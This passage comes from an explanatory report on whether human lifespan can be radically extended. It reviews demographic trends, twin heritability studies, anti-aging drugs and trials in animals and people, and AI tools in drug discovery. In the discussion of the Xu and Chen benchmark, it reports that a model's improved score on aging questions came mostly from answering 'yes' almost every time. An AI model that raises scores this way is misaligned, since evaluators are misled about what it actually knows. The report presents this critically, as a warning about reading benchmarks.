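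They also calculate that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut in deaths at every age, which is about what the Gompertz law implies. For women, they say, going from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, which is harder to explain because by the same law such a cut should add two years or more. But the main finding comes from recorded deaths, so it doesn't depend on this number.

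Olshansky and colleagues conclude that radical life extension "remains implausible in this century" unless it becomes possible to slow aging. Their paper's title, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, leaves out that condition. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* quotes de Grey's complaint that the Olshansky paper gives good evidence that large gains require a breakthrough, but no evidence that a breakthrough is implausible. He is right about the title, but the paper also says that the limits it describes "are not brick walls for longevity".

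### People already born

The figures in Olshansky's paper are for period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if they faced a single year's death rates throughout their lives. People born in that year will live longer than this if medicine improves. To estimate how long those people will live, demographers have to forecast future death rates.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would have had a life expectancy of 100. Their six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown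 of 37% to 52%, and no group born by 2000 is forecast to have a life expectancy of 100.

Forecasts like these have often been too pessimistic, so the researchers tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods underestimated how long these people would live, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. Doubling the predicted fall in death rates didn't eliminate the slowdown either. In Switzerland, it raised the gain in life expectancy from 0.20 to 0.32 years per year of birth, still below the 0.52 for earlier generations.

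This is because most of the slowdown has already happened. In Switzerland, 54% of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, and 70% from deaths before age 20. Earlier generations gained a great deal from falling child mortality, but so few children now die in rich countries that there is little left to gain.

The forecasts are less discouraging for today's adults than they first appear. A 40-year-old has already survived childhood, so slower progress against child mortality can't shorten the rest of her life. Deaths after 60 account for only 5% of the Swiss slowdown. She needs a large fall in death rates at older ages, and Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that a medical breakthrough could make their forecasts wrong. They also say that their results aren't evidence for or against a biological limit to life.

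### What past trends can and can't tell us

William Mair, who studies the biology of aging at Harvard, agrees that medicine didn't slow human aging between 1990 and 2019. But he points out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that nobody used any strategy meant to slow it. We therefore can't predict from the records what such a strategy would do. Similarly, nobody could have predicted from hepatitis C deaths before 2010 that drugs would soon cure nearly everyone who took them.

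Animal experiments give some reason to think that maximum human lifespan can increase. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that maximum lifespan rises in animals when scientists slow their aging with drugs, diet or genetic changes, and that doctors haven't yet tried this in people. If they haven't, we should expect that no one has lived much beyond the record of 122 years, whether or not such treatments would work.

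Ordinary medicine is unlikely to be enough, judging by past trends. Rich countries spent enormous sums on treating disease during these 30 years, yet life expectancy rose more slowly. Better access to existing care would help, since the richest 1% of Americans already lived to an average of about 88 in 2014. But that is at most about ten years above the national average, and some of the gap may exist because poor health makes people poorer. If AI tools only made present-day medicine better and cheaper, most people could expect a modest gain.

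Scientists who study these trends disagree mainly about how likely a breakthrough is. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad thinks the 2024 paper is well done but says it "changes nothing" about the bet, because both men had always agreed that someone could reach 150 only if scientists learned to slow aging, probably by about 2050. Olshansky is more skeptical that this will happen, though he calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* and wants more research on aging.

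### How much genes matter

If the pace of aging depends partly on genes, researchers could look for the genes that slow it and try to copy their effects with drugs. Earlier studies made this look unpromising. Twin studies suggested that genes explained 20 to 25% of the variation in human lifespan, and studies of large family trees put the figure as low as 6%.

Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%* that these estimates were too low because many of the people studied died of accidents and infections. If one identical twin died of typhoid at 25 and the other died of old age at 90, we can't tell much from their lifespans about whether their bodies aged alike. The usual method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. It estimates heritability as twice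 the difference between the lifespan correlations of the two kinds of twins. Random early deaths shrink that difference, which makes genes look less important.

The historical records of Danish and Swedish twins don't give enough causes of death to remove deaths from outside causes. Shenhar and colleagues therefore built two mathematical models of mortality, fitted them to the lifespans of real twins, and then set those deaths to zero. In their simulation of Danish twins born between 1870 and 1900, the correlation between identical twins' lifespans rose from about 0.23 to 0.5. Across all their data, which included twins raised apart and the siblings of American centenarians, they estimated the heritability of lifespan at about 55%.

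The estimate that human lifespan is roughly 50% heritable depends on models, but some evidence for it comes directly from twin data. Among Swedish twins born between 1900 and 1935, deaths from outside causes fell to about a third of their earlier level, and heritability roughly doubled even without any correction. Beckwith, in *The heritability of human lifespan is roughly 50%*, quotes two other scientists who say the finding strengthens the case for large searches for genes linked to long life.

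High heritability doesn't mean that genes fix how long a person can live. Shenhar and colleagues stress that heritability describes a particular population in a particular environment. Poor eyesight is highly heritable, but glasses correct it. Likewise, a drug that nobody has yet taken could lengthen everyone's life without changing their genes.

Nor does it mean that copying the genes of long-lived people would produce radical life extension. Suppose that, without accidents and infections, adult lifespans had a standard deviation of about 12 years. If genes explained 55% of the variance, their contribution would have a standard deviation of about nine years. A drug that gave an average person the genetic advantages of the luckiest one in forty would then add about 18 years. The drug would have to imitate many genes at once, and people would have to take it early in life to get the full benefit.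 Mair similarly expects research on people who age unusually well to help more people approach the present upper limit, but not to raise it. He thinks raising it would require changing the biology of aging itself, perhaps by rejuvenating cells and tissues.

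## What has slowed or reversed aging in animals and people

Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, count at least three diets, five single-gene mutations and eight drugs that slow aging in laboratory mice, but write that no drug is known to do so in humans. The hope is that AI can extend human life by finding a way to slow aging in humans too, or by finding something much better than the treatments that work in mice.

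### Drugs in mice

The most reliable results come from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has supported since 2004. The program tests each drug at three sites at once, in genetically varied mice of both sexes, whereas many claims about long-lived mice rest on a single laboratory and one inbred strain. Each test has enough mice for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, and the program publishes its failures. Experts suggest the drugs, but only about 15% of those the program accepts lengthen life at the first dose tried.

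Fourteen drugs or combinations have worked, but nine of them only in males, and nobody knows why. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, lengthened the lives of males but shortened those of females that started it at 16 months. Old females had about three times as much of it in their blood as old males, so it may have poisoned them.

Rapamycin has the best record. Soil bacteria from Easter Island make it, and doctors use it to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs. It inhibits mTOR, a protein that responds to nutrients by making cells grow more and recycle fewer of their worn-out parts. A mouse's body therefore responds to rapamycin, in some respects, as though food were scarce. At the highest dose the program has reported, given from nine months of age, rapamycin raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. At least twelve other groups have tested its effect on mouse lifespan,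 and nearly all of their studies found a gain (Lamming 2026, *Bench to bedside*).

Rapamycin also works when mice start it late. In the program's first rapamycin study, published in 2009, the mice were already 20 months old, roughly 60 in human terms. Lifespan still rose 9% in males and 13% in females. This is encouraging for middle-aged people because it suggests treatment doesn't have to begin before most of the damage has built up. *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* reports that the gain from treatment begun at nine months depended on the dose.

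Combining drugs has sometimes worked better than using one alone. Strong, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*, gave 559 mice rapamycin along with acarbose, a diabetes drug that limits the rise in blood sugar after meals, and compared them with 561 untreated mice. The untreated mice at the Texas site died unusually young, which exaggerated the drugs' benefit. Without that site, starting treatment at nine months raised median lifespan by 22% in females and 29% in males. For all 287 mice that started at nine months, including those in Texas, the gains were 28% and at least 34%. The females did no better than females given rapamycin alone in earlier studies. When treatment started at 16 months, again leaving out Texas, the median rose by 10% in females and not at all in males.

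Lamming's table of rapamycin studies includes an experiment with trametinib, a cancer drug that blocks a different growth signal. Mice given rapamycin every other week lived about 17% longer. When they were given trametinib as well, males lived 27% longer and females 35% longer. This gives some support to Batin and colleagues' hope of combining several small gains into a large one. But Austad and colleagues found many of the same changes in fat, muscle, liver and brain in ten kinds of slow-aging mice, and they suspect that the various treatments all put the body into the same slow-aging state. If so, a third or fourth drug might add very little.

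### Slower aging or less cancer

About 80% of the program's mice die of cancer, compared with roughly a fifth of Americans. A drug that only delayed cancer would therefore look much more impressive in these mice than in people.

We can estimate the difference with the same arithmetic that showed how little a cure for cancer would add to human life. A mouse's risk of death doubles about every three and a half months. A drug that halved the risk of dying from cancer and did nothing else would lower a mouse's total risk of death by 40% and add about 80 days, or 9% of a normal life. In people, it would lower the total risk by 10% and add just over a year. If the drug prevented every cancer death, mice would live about 29% longer, as much as males gained from rapamycin and acarbose, without aging any more slowly.

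Rapamycin seems to do more than prevent cancer. In one study, pathologists examined mice at 22 months, before most would have died, for ten kinds of tissue damage that become more common with age. Nine were less common in the mice on rapamycin, and the difference was statistically significant for five, which were in the liver, heart, tendons, adrenal glands and lining of the womb. Other experiments found slower decline in hearing, kidney function and learning.

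A healthier old mouse hasn't necessarily aged more slowly, though. In 2013, Neff and colleagues gave rapamycin to mice of several ages and found that many of its apparent benefits also appeared in young mice, which hadn't yet suffered the decline the drug was supposed to slow. Rapamycin may have improved those traits by a similar amount at every age, as glasses improve eyesight without slowing its deterioration. The drug probably slows some parts of aging in mice, but we don't know how much of the extra life comes from that and how much from having fewer tumors.

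### Eating less

Calorie restriction is the oldest treatment and the one with the clearest effect on aging in rodents. Researchers showed in 1935 that rodents live longer if they eat about 30% less than they would choose to. It works in many strains and in both sexes, and by the late 1990s biologists had found that it delays cancer and dozens of other age-related changes. But it can weaken the immune system, which matters less in a clean laboratory than elsewhere.

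Two teams, one at the University of Wisconsin and the other at the National Institute on Aging, tested calorie restriction in nearly 200 rhesus monkeys between 1987 and 2017. Monkeys that ate less lived longer in Wisconsin but not at the institute, probably mainly because the Wisconsin comparison monkeys were heavier from a more sugary diet. The Wisconsin result may therefore show only that overeating shortens a monkey's life. The teams also started some monkeys at different ages and made different decisions about treating their illnesses. Both teams found that eating less had some health benefits.

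Rapamycin may work better in primates. The Barshop Institute (2025) in San Antonio announced that Adam Salmon's team had concluded that the drug lengthens the lives of marmosets, small monkeys that age much faster than we do. According to Lamming, the team studied 66 middle-aged animals, and those on rapamycin lived about 15% longer. This would be the best evidence yet that a drug can slow aging in a primate. But the full results were still unpublished in May 2026, and with so few animals the true figure could be much higher or lower.

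### Removing senescent cells

Senescent cells are damaged cells that have stopped dividing but haven't died. They help wounds heal, but they accumulate with age and keep releasing inflammatory substances. Drugs called senolytics kill them. Rapamycin instead suppresses their harmful secretions, according to *Insights into the therapeutic strategies for aging and aging-associated diseases*. This could be one of the ways it helps mice.

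In 2016, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that they had engineered mice so that a drug would kill many of their senescent cells. Mice that received the drug twice a week from the age of one year lived about 25% longer. Two years later, a team gave ordinary mice two drugs, dasatinib and quercetin, starting at 24 to 27 months. The treated mice lived 36% longer from that point, but because mice of that age have only a few months left, their total lifespan increased by only about 6%.

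The Interventions Testing Program has since tested fisetin, a plant compound that seemed in earlier work to clear senescent cells and lengthen life. It had no significant effect on lifespan in male or female mice. Fisetin may be a poor senolytic, at least at that dose, so this is only weak evidence against the other results. But no study as rigorous as the program's has yet shown that removing senescent cells makes normal mice live longer.

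### Partial reprogramming

Partial reprogramming is meant to make old cells young again, while most treatments for aging try to slow or remove damage. Cells in the eye and the liver have the same DNA but use different genes, partly because of chemical marks on the DNA and the proteins that package it. These marks become less orderly with age. David Sinclair, a geneticist at Harvard, argues that this loss of information is a large part of aging and that cells can recover the information.

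In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. In a living body this would be disastrous, because a nerve cell in the eye, for example, could no longer carry signals to the brain and might grow into a tumor. Biologists therefore try to turn the genes on just long enough to make the cell younger without erasing its identity. Many leave out one of the four, c-MYC, because it is linked to cancer. The other three, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, are together called OSK. Some researchers are now using AI to redesign the proteins these genes make.

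The first sign that this could work in a living animal came in 2016, when researchers switched on all four genes for two days a week in mice with a disease that causes premature aging. The mice lived about 30% longer but still died very young. In 2020, Sinclair's laboratory used a virus to deliver OSK to the eyes of old mice and mice with a form of glaucoma, and restored some of their vision.

Only one well-known experiment has tested whether partial reprogramming extends the lives of normal old mice. In 2024, scientists at the company Rejuvenate Bio reported delivering OSK throughout the bodies of 124-week-old males. Untreated mice lived for a median of about nine more weeks, and treated mice for about eighteen and a half. The company described this as a 109% increase in remaining life, which is about a 7% increase in total life. Mice gain more than that when rapamycin is added to their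 food at 20 months of age. The treated mice were also less frail, so the result is promising, but independent laboratories need to repeat it with more animals and with females.

### Replacing tissues and organs

Chinen's hopes for replacing worn-out body parts rest partly on Jean Hébert, who wrote *Replacing Aging* and now runs a program at ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds ambitious medical research. Hébert works on the hardest part of the problem, the brain. He proposes to replace its tissue a little at a time so that new cells can take over the work of the old, because swapping the whole brain at once would mean losing the person.

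People who receive a kidney transplant usually live years longer than similar patients who stay on dialysis. But a new kidney leaves the patient with an old heart and brain, so replacing one organ has the same limit as curing one disease. Young organs might sometimes help the rest of the body. In a small experiment published in 2003, older female mice lived longer after researchers gave them ovaries from young mice. Nobody has replaced enough of an old mammal's body to find out how much longer it would live.

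### Why gains shrink from worms to people

Mutations that reduce growth signals show the usual pattern of larger gains in worms than in mice. In the worm *C. elegans*, a single mutation of this kind can double lifespan. In mice, mutations that block growth hormone typically add 20 to 40% to lifespan, and the Ames dwarf mouse lives more than 40% longer than normal. Some people in Ecuador can't respond to growth hormone because of a similar mutation. They are very short and rarely develop cancer or diabetes, but nobody has shown that they live longer than their relatives.

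Worms are unusual in ways that make their lives easier to extend. A young worm that runs out of food can halt its development and wait for better conditions, and some of the mutations seem to work through this ability. Nearly all of an adult worm's cells have stopped dividing, so its risk of cancer is low. Treatments that work in mice can also fail in worms, because some drugs, such as acarbose, act on parts of digestion that worms don't have.

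Humans already live about 30 times as long as mice. Our ancestors may have evolved some of the same protections that mice get from a drug or a mutation, in which case the same drug or mutation would extend our lives less. De Grey makes a similar argument about low-calorie diets. If the body slows its aging to survive a famine, it only needs to gain about as much time as the famine lasts, which is a large part of a mouse's life but a small part of ours.

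Another reason is that researchers choose drugs for mouse studies because the drugs did unusually well in worms or in an earlier mouse study, and some of those results were partly luck. We should therefore expect such drugs to do worse on average the next time, even if the biology is the same. Other teams had reported that metformin, nicotinamide riboside and alpha-ketoglutarate lengthen the lives of mice, but the Interventions Testing Program couldn't confirm any of the three.

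Gains don't always shrink between worms and mice. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* describes two worm experiments in which rapamycin lengthened life by 9% and 29%, about the same range as in mice. The largest gains in worm lifespan come from mutations, which we can't give to adults. In mice, too, some of the benefit depends on what happens before puberty. When researchers gave young Ames dwarf mice growth hormone for six weeks, the mice lost their extra lifespan.

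Medical records give another reason for caution. Acarbose, canagliflozin and captopril all lengthen life in mice of at least one sex, and doctors have prescribed them to many people for diabetes or high blood pressure. If any of these drugs had added 20 years to patients' lives, someone would probably have noticed. A gain of a few years could have been missed, because the patients were ill and mostly started taking the drugs late in life.

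### What trials in people have found

Rapamycin is the obvious drug to try in people, and many already take it without proof that it slows human aging. Live in the Future reports that American clinics prescribe it to thousands of people for this purpose, at $30 to $80 a month. The best-known trial, PEARL, gave healthy adults aged 50 to 85 a weekly dose or a placebo for 48 weeks, and a little over 100 people finished. The drug caused no serious safety problems, but it didn't significantly reduce the fat around people's organs, the trial's main measure. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. VitaDAO (2026), which funds longevity research, helped pay for a trial of weekly rapamycin with exercise, published in April. The trial enrolled 40 inactive people aged 65 to 85 and lasted 13 weeks, far too short to show whether anyone aged more slowly.

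Results in particular organs are mixed. Lamming describes a pilot study in which a low daily dose improved several measures of heart function in older men without heart disease. In people with mild cognitive impairment, the same dose didn't change markers of Alzheimer's, probably because too little of the drug reached the brain. Six weeks of a related drug, everolimus, improved older people's response to a flu vaccine. But in a much larger trial run by the company resTORbio in 2019, another drug of this type didn't prevent respiratory illness.

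Side effects are a bigger problem for people than for mice. Rapamycin can raise blood sugar and blood fats, and it suppresses the immune system, which matters less to an animal in a clean cage. Lamming thinks much of the harm comes from long exposure to high doses, which inhibits a second form of mTOR that the body needs. This is why most people who take rapamycin for aging take it once a week. That schedule is probably safer but may do less good. The right dose may also depend on the patient. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (Zhavoronkov and Mishra, 2026) suggests that rapamycin could help someone with too much inflammation but slow the recovery of a frail person with a wound to heal.

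The main test of calorie restriction in people is CALERIE, a two-year American trial with 218 healthy adults who weren't obese. Those in the treatment group tried to eat 25% less, but managed only about 12% on average, even with a great deal of professional help. Their blood pressure, cholesterol and other signs of heart health improved. They also aged 2 to 3% more slowly by one blood-based estimate, though other estimates showed no change. Austad and colleagues point out that the trial excluded people who already exercised as much as official guidelines recommend, so we can't tell how much a fit person would gain. They add that people who have chosen to eat very little for years seem no healthier than others who are equally lean.

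Trials of senolytics have mostly been small, and each has focused on one disease or part of the body. In the first, published in 2019, 14 patients with a fatal lung disease took dasatinib and quercetin for three weeks. Afterward they could walk farther, but the trial had no placebo group. The next year, an injection meant to clear senescent cells from arthritic knees did no better than a placebo in a trial with 183 patients. In 2024 researchers reported that taking dasatinib and quercetin occasionally for 20 weeks had not reduced bone loss overall in a trial of 60 older women. None of these trials was designed to test whether senolytics lengthen life.

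### The first reprogramming trial

In June 2026, Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, announced that a patient had received its partial reprogramming treatment, ER-100. This was the first time anyone had tried partial reprogramming in a person (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). The trial is for people with glaucoma or with a condition in which poor blood flow suddenly damages the optic nerve. Fewer than 20 people will take part, at clinics in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Charleston, according to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality*.

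A doctor injects a harmless virus carrying the three OSK genes into one eye. The patient then takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, daily for eight weeks to activate the genes. If the cells start to lose their identity, doctors can stop the antibiotic, which should turn the genes off again. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that the company chose the eye partly because any harm should stay there.

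In October, Life Biosciences (2026) released results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma. None had a serious side effect in the first 56 days, and the independent safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the three could detect fainter light at 28% or more of the points in their visual field. This is weak evidence that the treatment works. There was no comparison group, the patients knew they had been treated, and scores on this test often vary between visits and tend to improve with practice.

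The trial is still running and mainly tests safety. Even if it goes very well, it will show only that doctors can improve one kind of cell in one organ. In late November, Griffin, a newsletter writer who is enthusiastic about the treatment, still described the theory behind it as unproven in people (*Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, 2026). Treating a whole body would be much harder, because doctors would have to get the genes into many organs at suitable doses, and a mistake in any organ could cause cancer.

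### The size of the gains

If the results in animals carried over to people in full, as a percentage of lifespan, taking rapamycin from early adulthood would add about 21 years to a life of 82, and taking it with trametinib would add up to 29. Both would be large gains. Starting rapamycin at about 60 would add perhaps 7 to 12 years. But biologists have little reason to expect the full percentage, and Chinen thinks rapamycin will probably add single-digit years of health at best. The evidence therefore suggests that existing treatments would give people a modest gain, and no trial has yet confirmed even that. No treatment has come close to an open-ended gain in a mammal, and even the longest-lived mice grow old and die, usually before they are five.

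No treatment has clearly reversed aging throughout a mammal's body and made it live longer as a result. This is hard to judge partly because experts don't agree on what rejuvenation means, according to a survey cited by Zhavoronkov and Mishra. Judged only by death rates, rapamycin might qualify, since mice that start it at 20 months gain about as much time as if they had become three or four months younger. But a drug that only prevented cancer could produce the same gain.

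The Rejuvenate Bio experiment comes closer, because the mice became less frail as well as living longer. So does a 2023 experiment in which researchers surgically joined old mice to young ones for three months so that they shared a blood supply. After being separated, the old mice looked younger on several molecular measures and lived about 10% longer than old mice that had been joined to other old mice. In both experiments, the mice gained a few months of life at most. A convincing reversal would return two-year-old mice to roughly the health and death rate of one-year-olds, and they would then live for about another year.

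## What AI tools have added to biomedical research

Treatments already tested in animals would probably extend people's lives modestly at best, so a large gain depends on finding something better. A new drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, biologists test it in cells and animals, and doctors try it in people. AI now helps with every step, though it has helped much more with designing molecules than with predicting their effects in patients.

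One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, which the drug company Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease mostly affects older people and scars their lungs until they struggle to breathe.

### Choosing a target

Insilico's software searched gene activity data for proteins that might drive the scarring, and picked out an enzyme called TNIK. Zuojun Xu, who leads the drug's current trial, says in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. The company also scored TNIK against the hallmarks of aging. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026), TNIK scored highly on six, so the company thought one drug might act on both the disease and aging.

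A mistake at this stage is expensive. If a company chooses the wrong protein, the drug won't work, however good its chemistry, and the company may not find out until years later, when patients don't improve.

Choosing a target for aging itself is harder, because scientists don't agree on what drives it. Zhavoronkov and Mishra propose ranking targets by how much easier each would make it to safely return an aged body to good function. They haven't yet trained a system to do this, but they expect their ranking to predict success in patients better than either hallmark scores or improved biomarkers alone. But Insilico, which Zhavoronkov also runs, offers mainly those two measures as evidence that rentosertib might act on aging.

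### Designing a molecule

AlphaFold and similar programs help chemists by predicting the target protein's folded shape. A drug typically works by fitting into a pocket in that shape. AlphaFold compares the protein's chain of amino acids with related chains from many species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one alone would have spoiled the fit. The program combines such clues with patterns learned from known structures to predict each atom's position and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is.

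Generative design programs learn from known compounds how atoms can fit together, then propose new molecules and score them on properties such as how tightly they should bind and how well the body should absorb them. The scores guide the next round of proposals. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that for rentosertib, the program generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with a particular point on TNIK. The final design also has a water-repelling part that fills a deep pocket in the protein.

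*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico puts its average time from starting a project to naming a candidate at 13 months, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that AI has made this stage at least twice as fast.

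A predicted structure usually shows a protein in one position, but many proteins change shape as they work. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that the method suited TNIK because the protein has one dominant shape that a drug can bind. Chemists might have had less success with a more flexible target. They also can't tell from a good fit whether a molecule will harm the liver or whether blocking the protein will help anyone.

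AlphaFold and Insilico's design software are both narrow systems, of the kind that most proposed bans would leave legal.

### Predicting what happens in a cell

Researchers would save much more time if a computer could predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in its genes. Several groups have trained large "cell models" on measurements of gene activity from millions of individual cells. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested five of these models and two other deep-learning programs against very simple methods.

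One test of AI programs used data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes together. The programs learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. None of them did better than a simple method that added together the effects of the two genes. In a separate test on genes that weren't altered in the training data, the programs didn't consistently do better than a method that always predicted the average effect.

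This is a poor result, because addition can never reveal that two genes do something together that neither does alone, and biologists want a cell model largely to find such surprises. Newer models have been trained on many more experiments of this kind, and some of their developers, including the Arc Institute in California, report that they beat simple methods. But these models predict what happens in cells in a dish, and are still far from predicting what happens in a 70-year-old.

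Language models can fail a similar test. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) gave several models questions about aging and longevity. Always choosing the same answer would have scored 54%. A small model that Zhavoronkov and colleagues had trained on aging data scored 63%, but a general model about eight times its size scored only 20% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

Xu and Chen then used a program to search for better instructions for the general model, which raised its score substantially, to about 54%. But on the questions about mortality, the model was now answering "yes" at least 94% of the time, and "yes" was the most common correct answer. A rising score on a biology test therefore may not mean that a model understands more biology. Both models are far weaker than the best general systems of 2026, so we can't infer from these results how well those systems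 would do.

### What rentosertib did in patients

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of rentosertib in 71 patients in China, which followed a safety trial in 78 healthy people. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The trial mainly tested safety. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had an adverse event, compared with 71% of those on the placebo. Liver damage and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

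The researchers also measured how much air patients could blow out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease gets worse. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on the placebo.

Groups this small leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the change was a gain of 11 to 186 ml at the highest dose, and a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml on the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the drug's benefit at about 119 ml, give or take about 125 ml, so the true benefit could be zero. Patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing, but the researchers called the overall data on quality of life "largely inconclusive," according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

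In September 2026, Insilico and several universities published a second analysis of the trial that looked for effects on aging. They measured nearly 3,000 proteins in blood samples from 42 of the patients and ran the results through six aging clocks, statistical models that estimate biological age. Öz (2026) reports in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* that all six gave a lower age for people who took the drug. After four weeks, some clocks showed a drop of about three years. The estimates then stopped falling, although treatment continued for another eight weeks.

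All six clocks used the same blood samples from 42 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Arab48's *دواء صممه الذكاء الاصطناعي يعكس مؤشرات الشيخوخة* (2026), 21 of the 54 comparisons between doses and dates were statistically significant. That is many more than chance would usually produce, so the drug probably did change something in the blood. But lung disease also changes blood proteins, so patients might have looked younger only because their lungs improved.

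The researchers checked for this and found that changes in lung function accounted for only part of the effect. The dose that helped the lungs most also wasn't the one that lowered the age estimates most. They agreed that these findings didn't prove a separate effect on aging. Vadim Gladyshev of Harvard, a co-author, pointed out that the group was small and that nobody had tested the drug in healthy people. The researchers also didn't show that the patients would live longer.

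A larger trial began the same month. Insilico Medicine plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers, treat them for a year, and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines. Xu expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, and half of the people with this disease die within about that time.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

Rentosertib could be a lucky exception, but Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked at AI-discovered drugs as a group in a 2024 paper, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* By the end of 2023, 24 of these drugs had finished Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and 21 had succeeded. That is close to 90%, well above the historical rate. Ten had finished Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. Four of those, or 40%, had succeeded, which is about the industry's usual rate.

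AI seems to help companies make molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but it hasn't clearly helped them choose drugs that work. The numbers are too small to be sure, since four successes out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Companies that call their drugs AI-discovered use AI in very different ways, and some of their targets were already well known.

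Better results in Phase I would still be valuable. Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that if these rates held, and Phase III went as it usually does, the share of drugs that go from first human trial to approval would rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%. A company could then get nearly twice as many medicines from the same number of attempts. But Phase III tests whether a drug is safe and effective in large numbers of patients, and in 2025 *AI Meets IPF*, a paper by the researchers behind rentosertib, reported that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet completed clinical testing successfully.

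### Redesigned reprogramming proteins

The natural proteins used in reprogramming turn fewer than 1% of adult cells into stem cells and take several weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Partners with Retro Biosciences to Engineer Stem Cell Proteins with AI*. In August 2025, OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences announced that they had used AI to design better versions.

The model they used, GPT-4b micro, falls between narrow and general AI. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes it as a miniature version of GPT-4o, one of the company's general language models, specialized for protein engineering. GPT-4b micro generated new amino acid sequences for two of the proteins, SOX2 and KLF4, and Retro's scientists tested them in human cells. Cells given the best versions produced markers of reprogramming at 50 times the level of cells given the natural proteins.

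Those markers are signs that a cell is turning into a stem cell. Making stem cells is useful for growing replacement tissue in the laboratory. But to rejuvenate cells inside the body, doctors need to stop the change partway, and a more powerful protein could make that harder. The companies also reported that treated cells had less DNA damage, which is closer to what a treatment for aging would need to do, but they didn't show that any animal became younger or lived longer.

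The companies say they repeated the main result with cells from several donors and with different ways of delivering the proteins. But they had an interest in the claim, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, put $180 million into Retro. We can't put much weight on the figure of 50 until an independent laboratory gets the same result.

### An enzyme found by a general model

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced the first result from a biology laboratory the company set up that spring. Anthropic says Claude, its general AI model, made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists."

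Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* describes how about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, a series of short DNA repeats sits beside one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein. CRISPR has similar repeats. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

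An expert might have needed weeks or months to narrow the genes down to 20. The agents put in about 20,000 hours in total, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. So the result owes a lot to the number of agents, and it's a small example of Amodei's idea of millions of AI biologists looking for the next CRISPR.

The discovery's importance is unclear, since nobody knows what the system does. The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that biologists had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic credits Claude only with noticing the repeats and the extra protein. Other scientists haven't yet formally reviewed the work, though the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic released.

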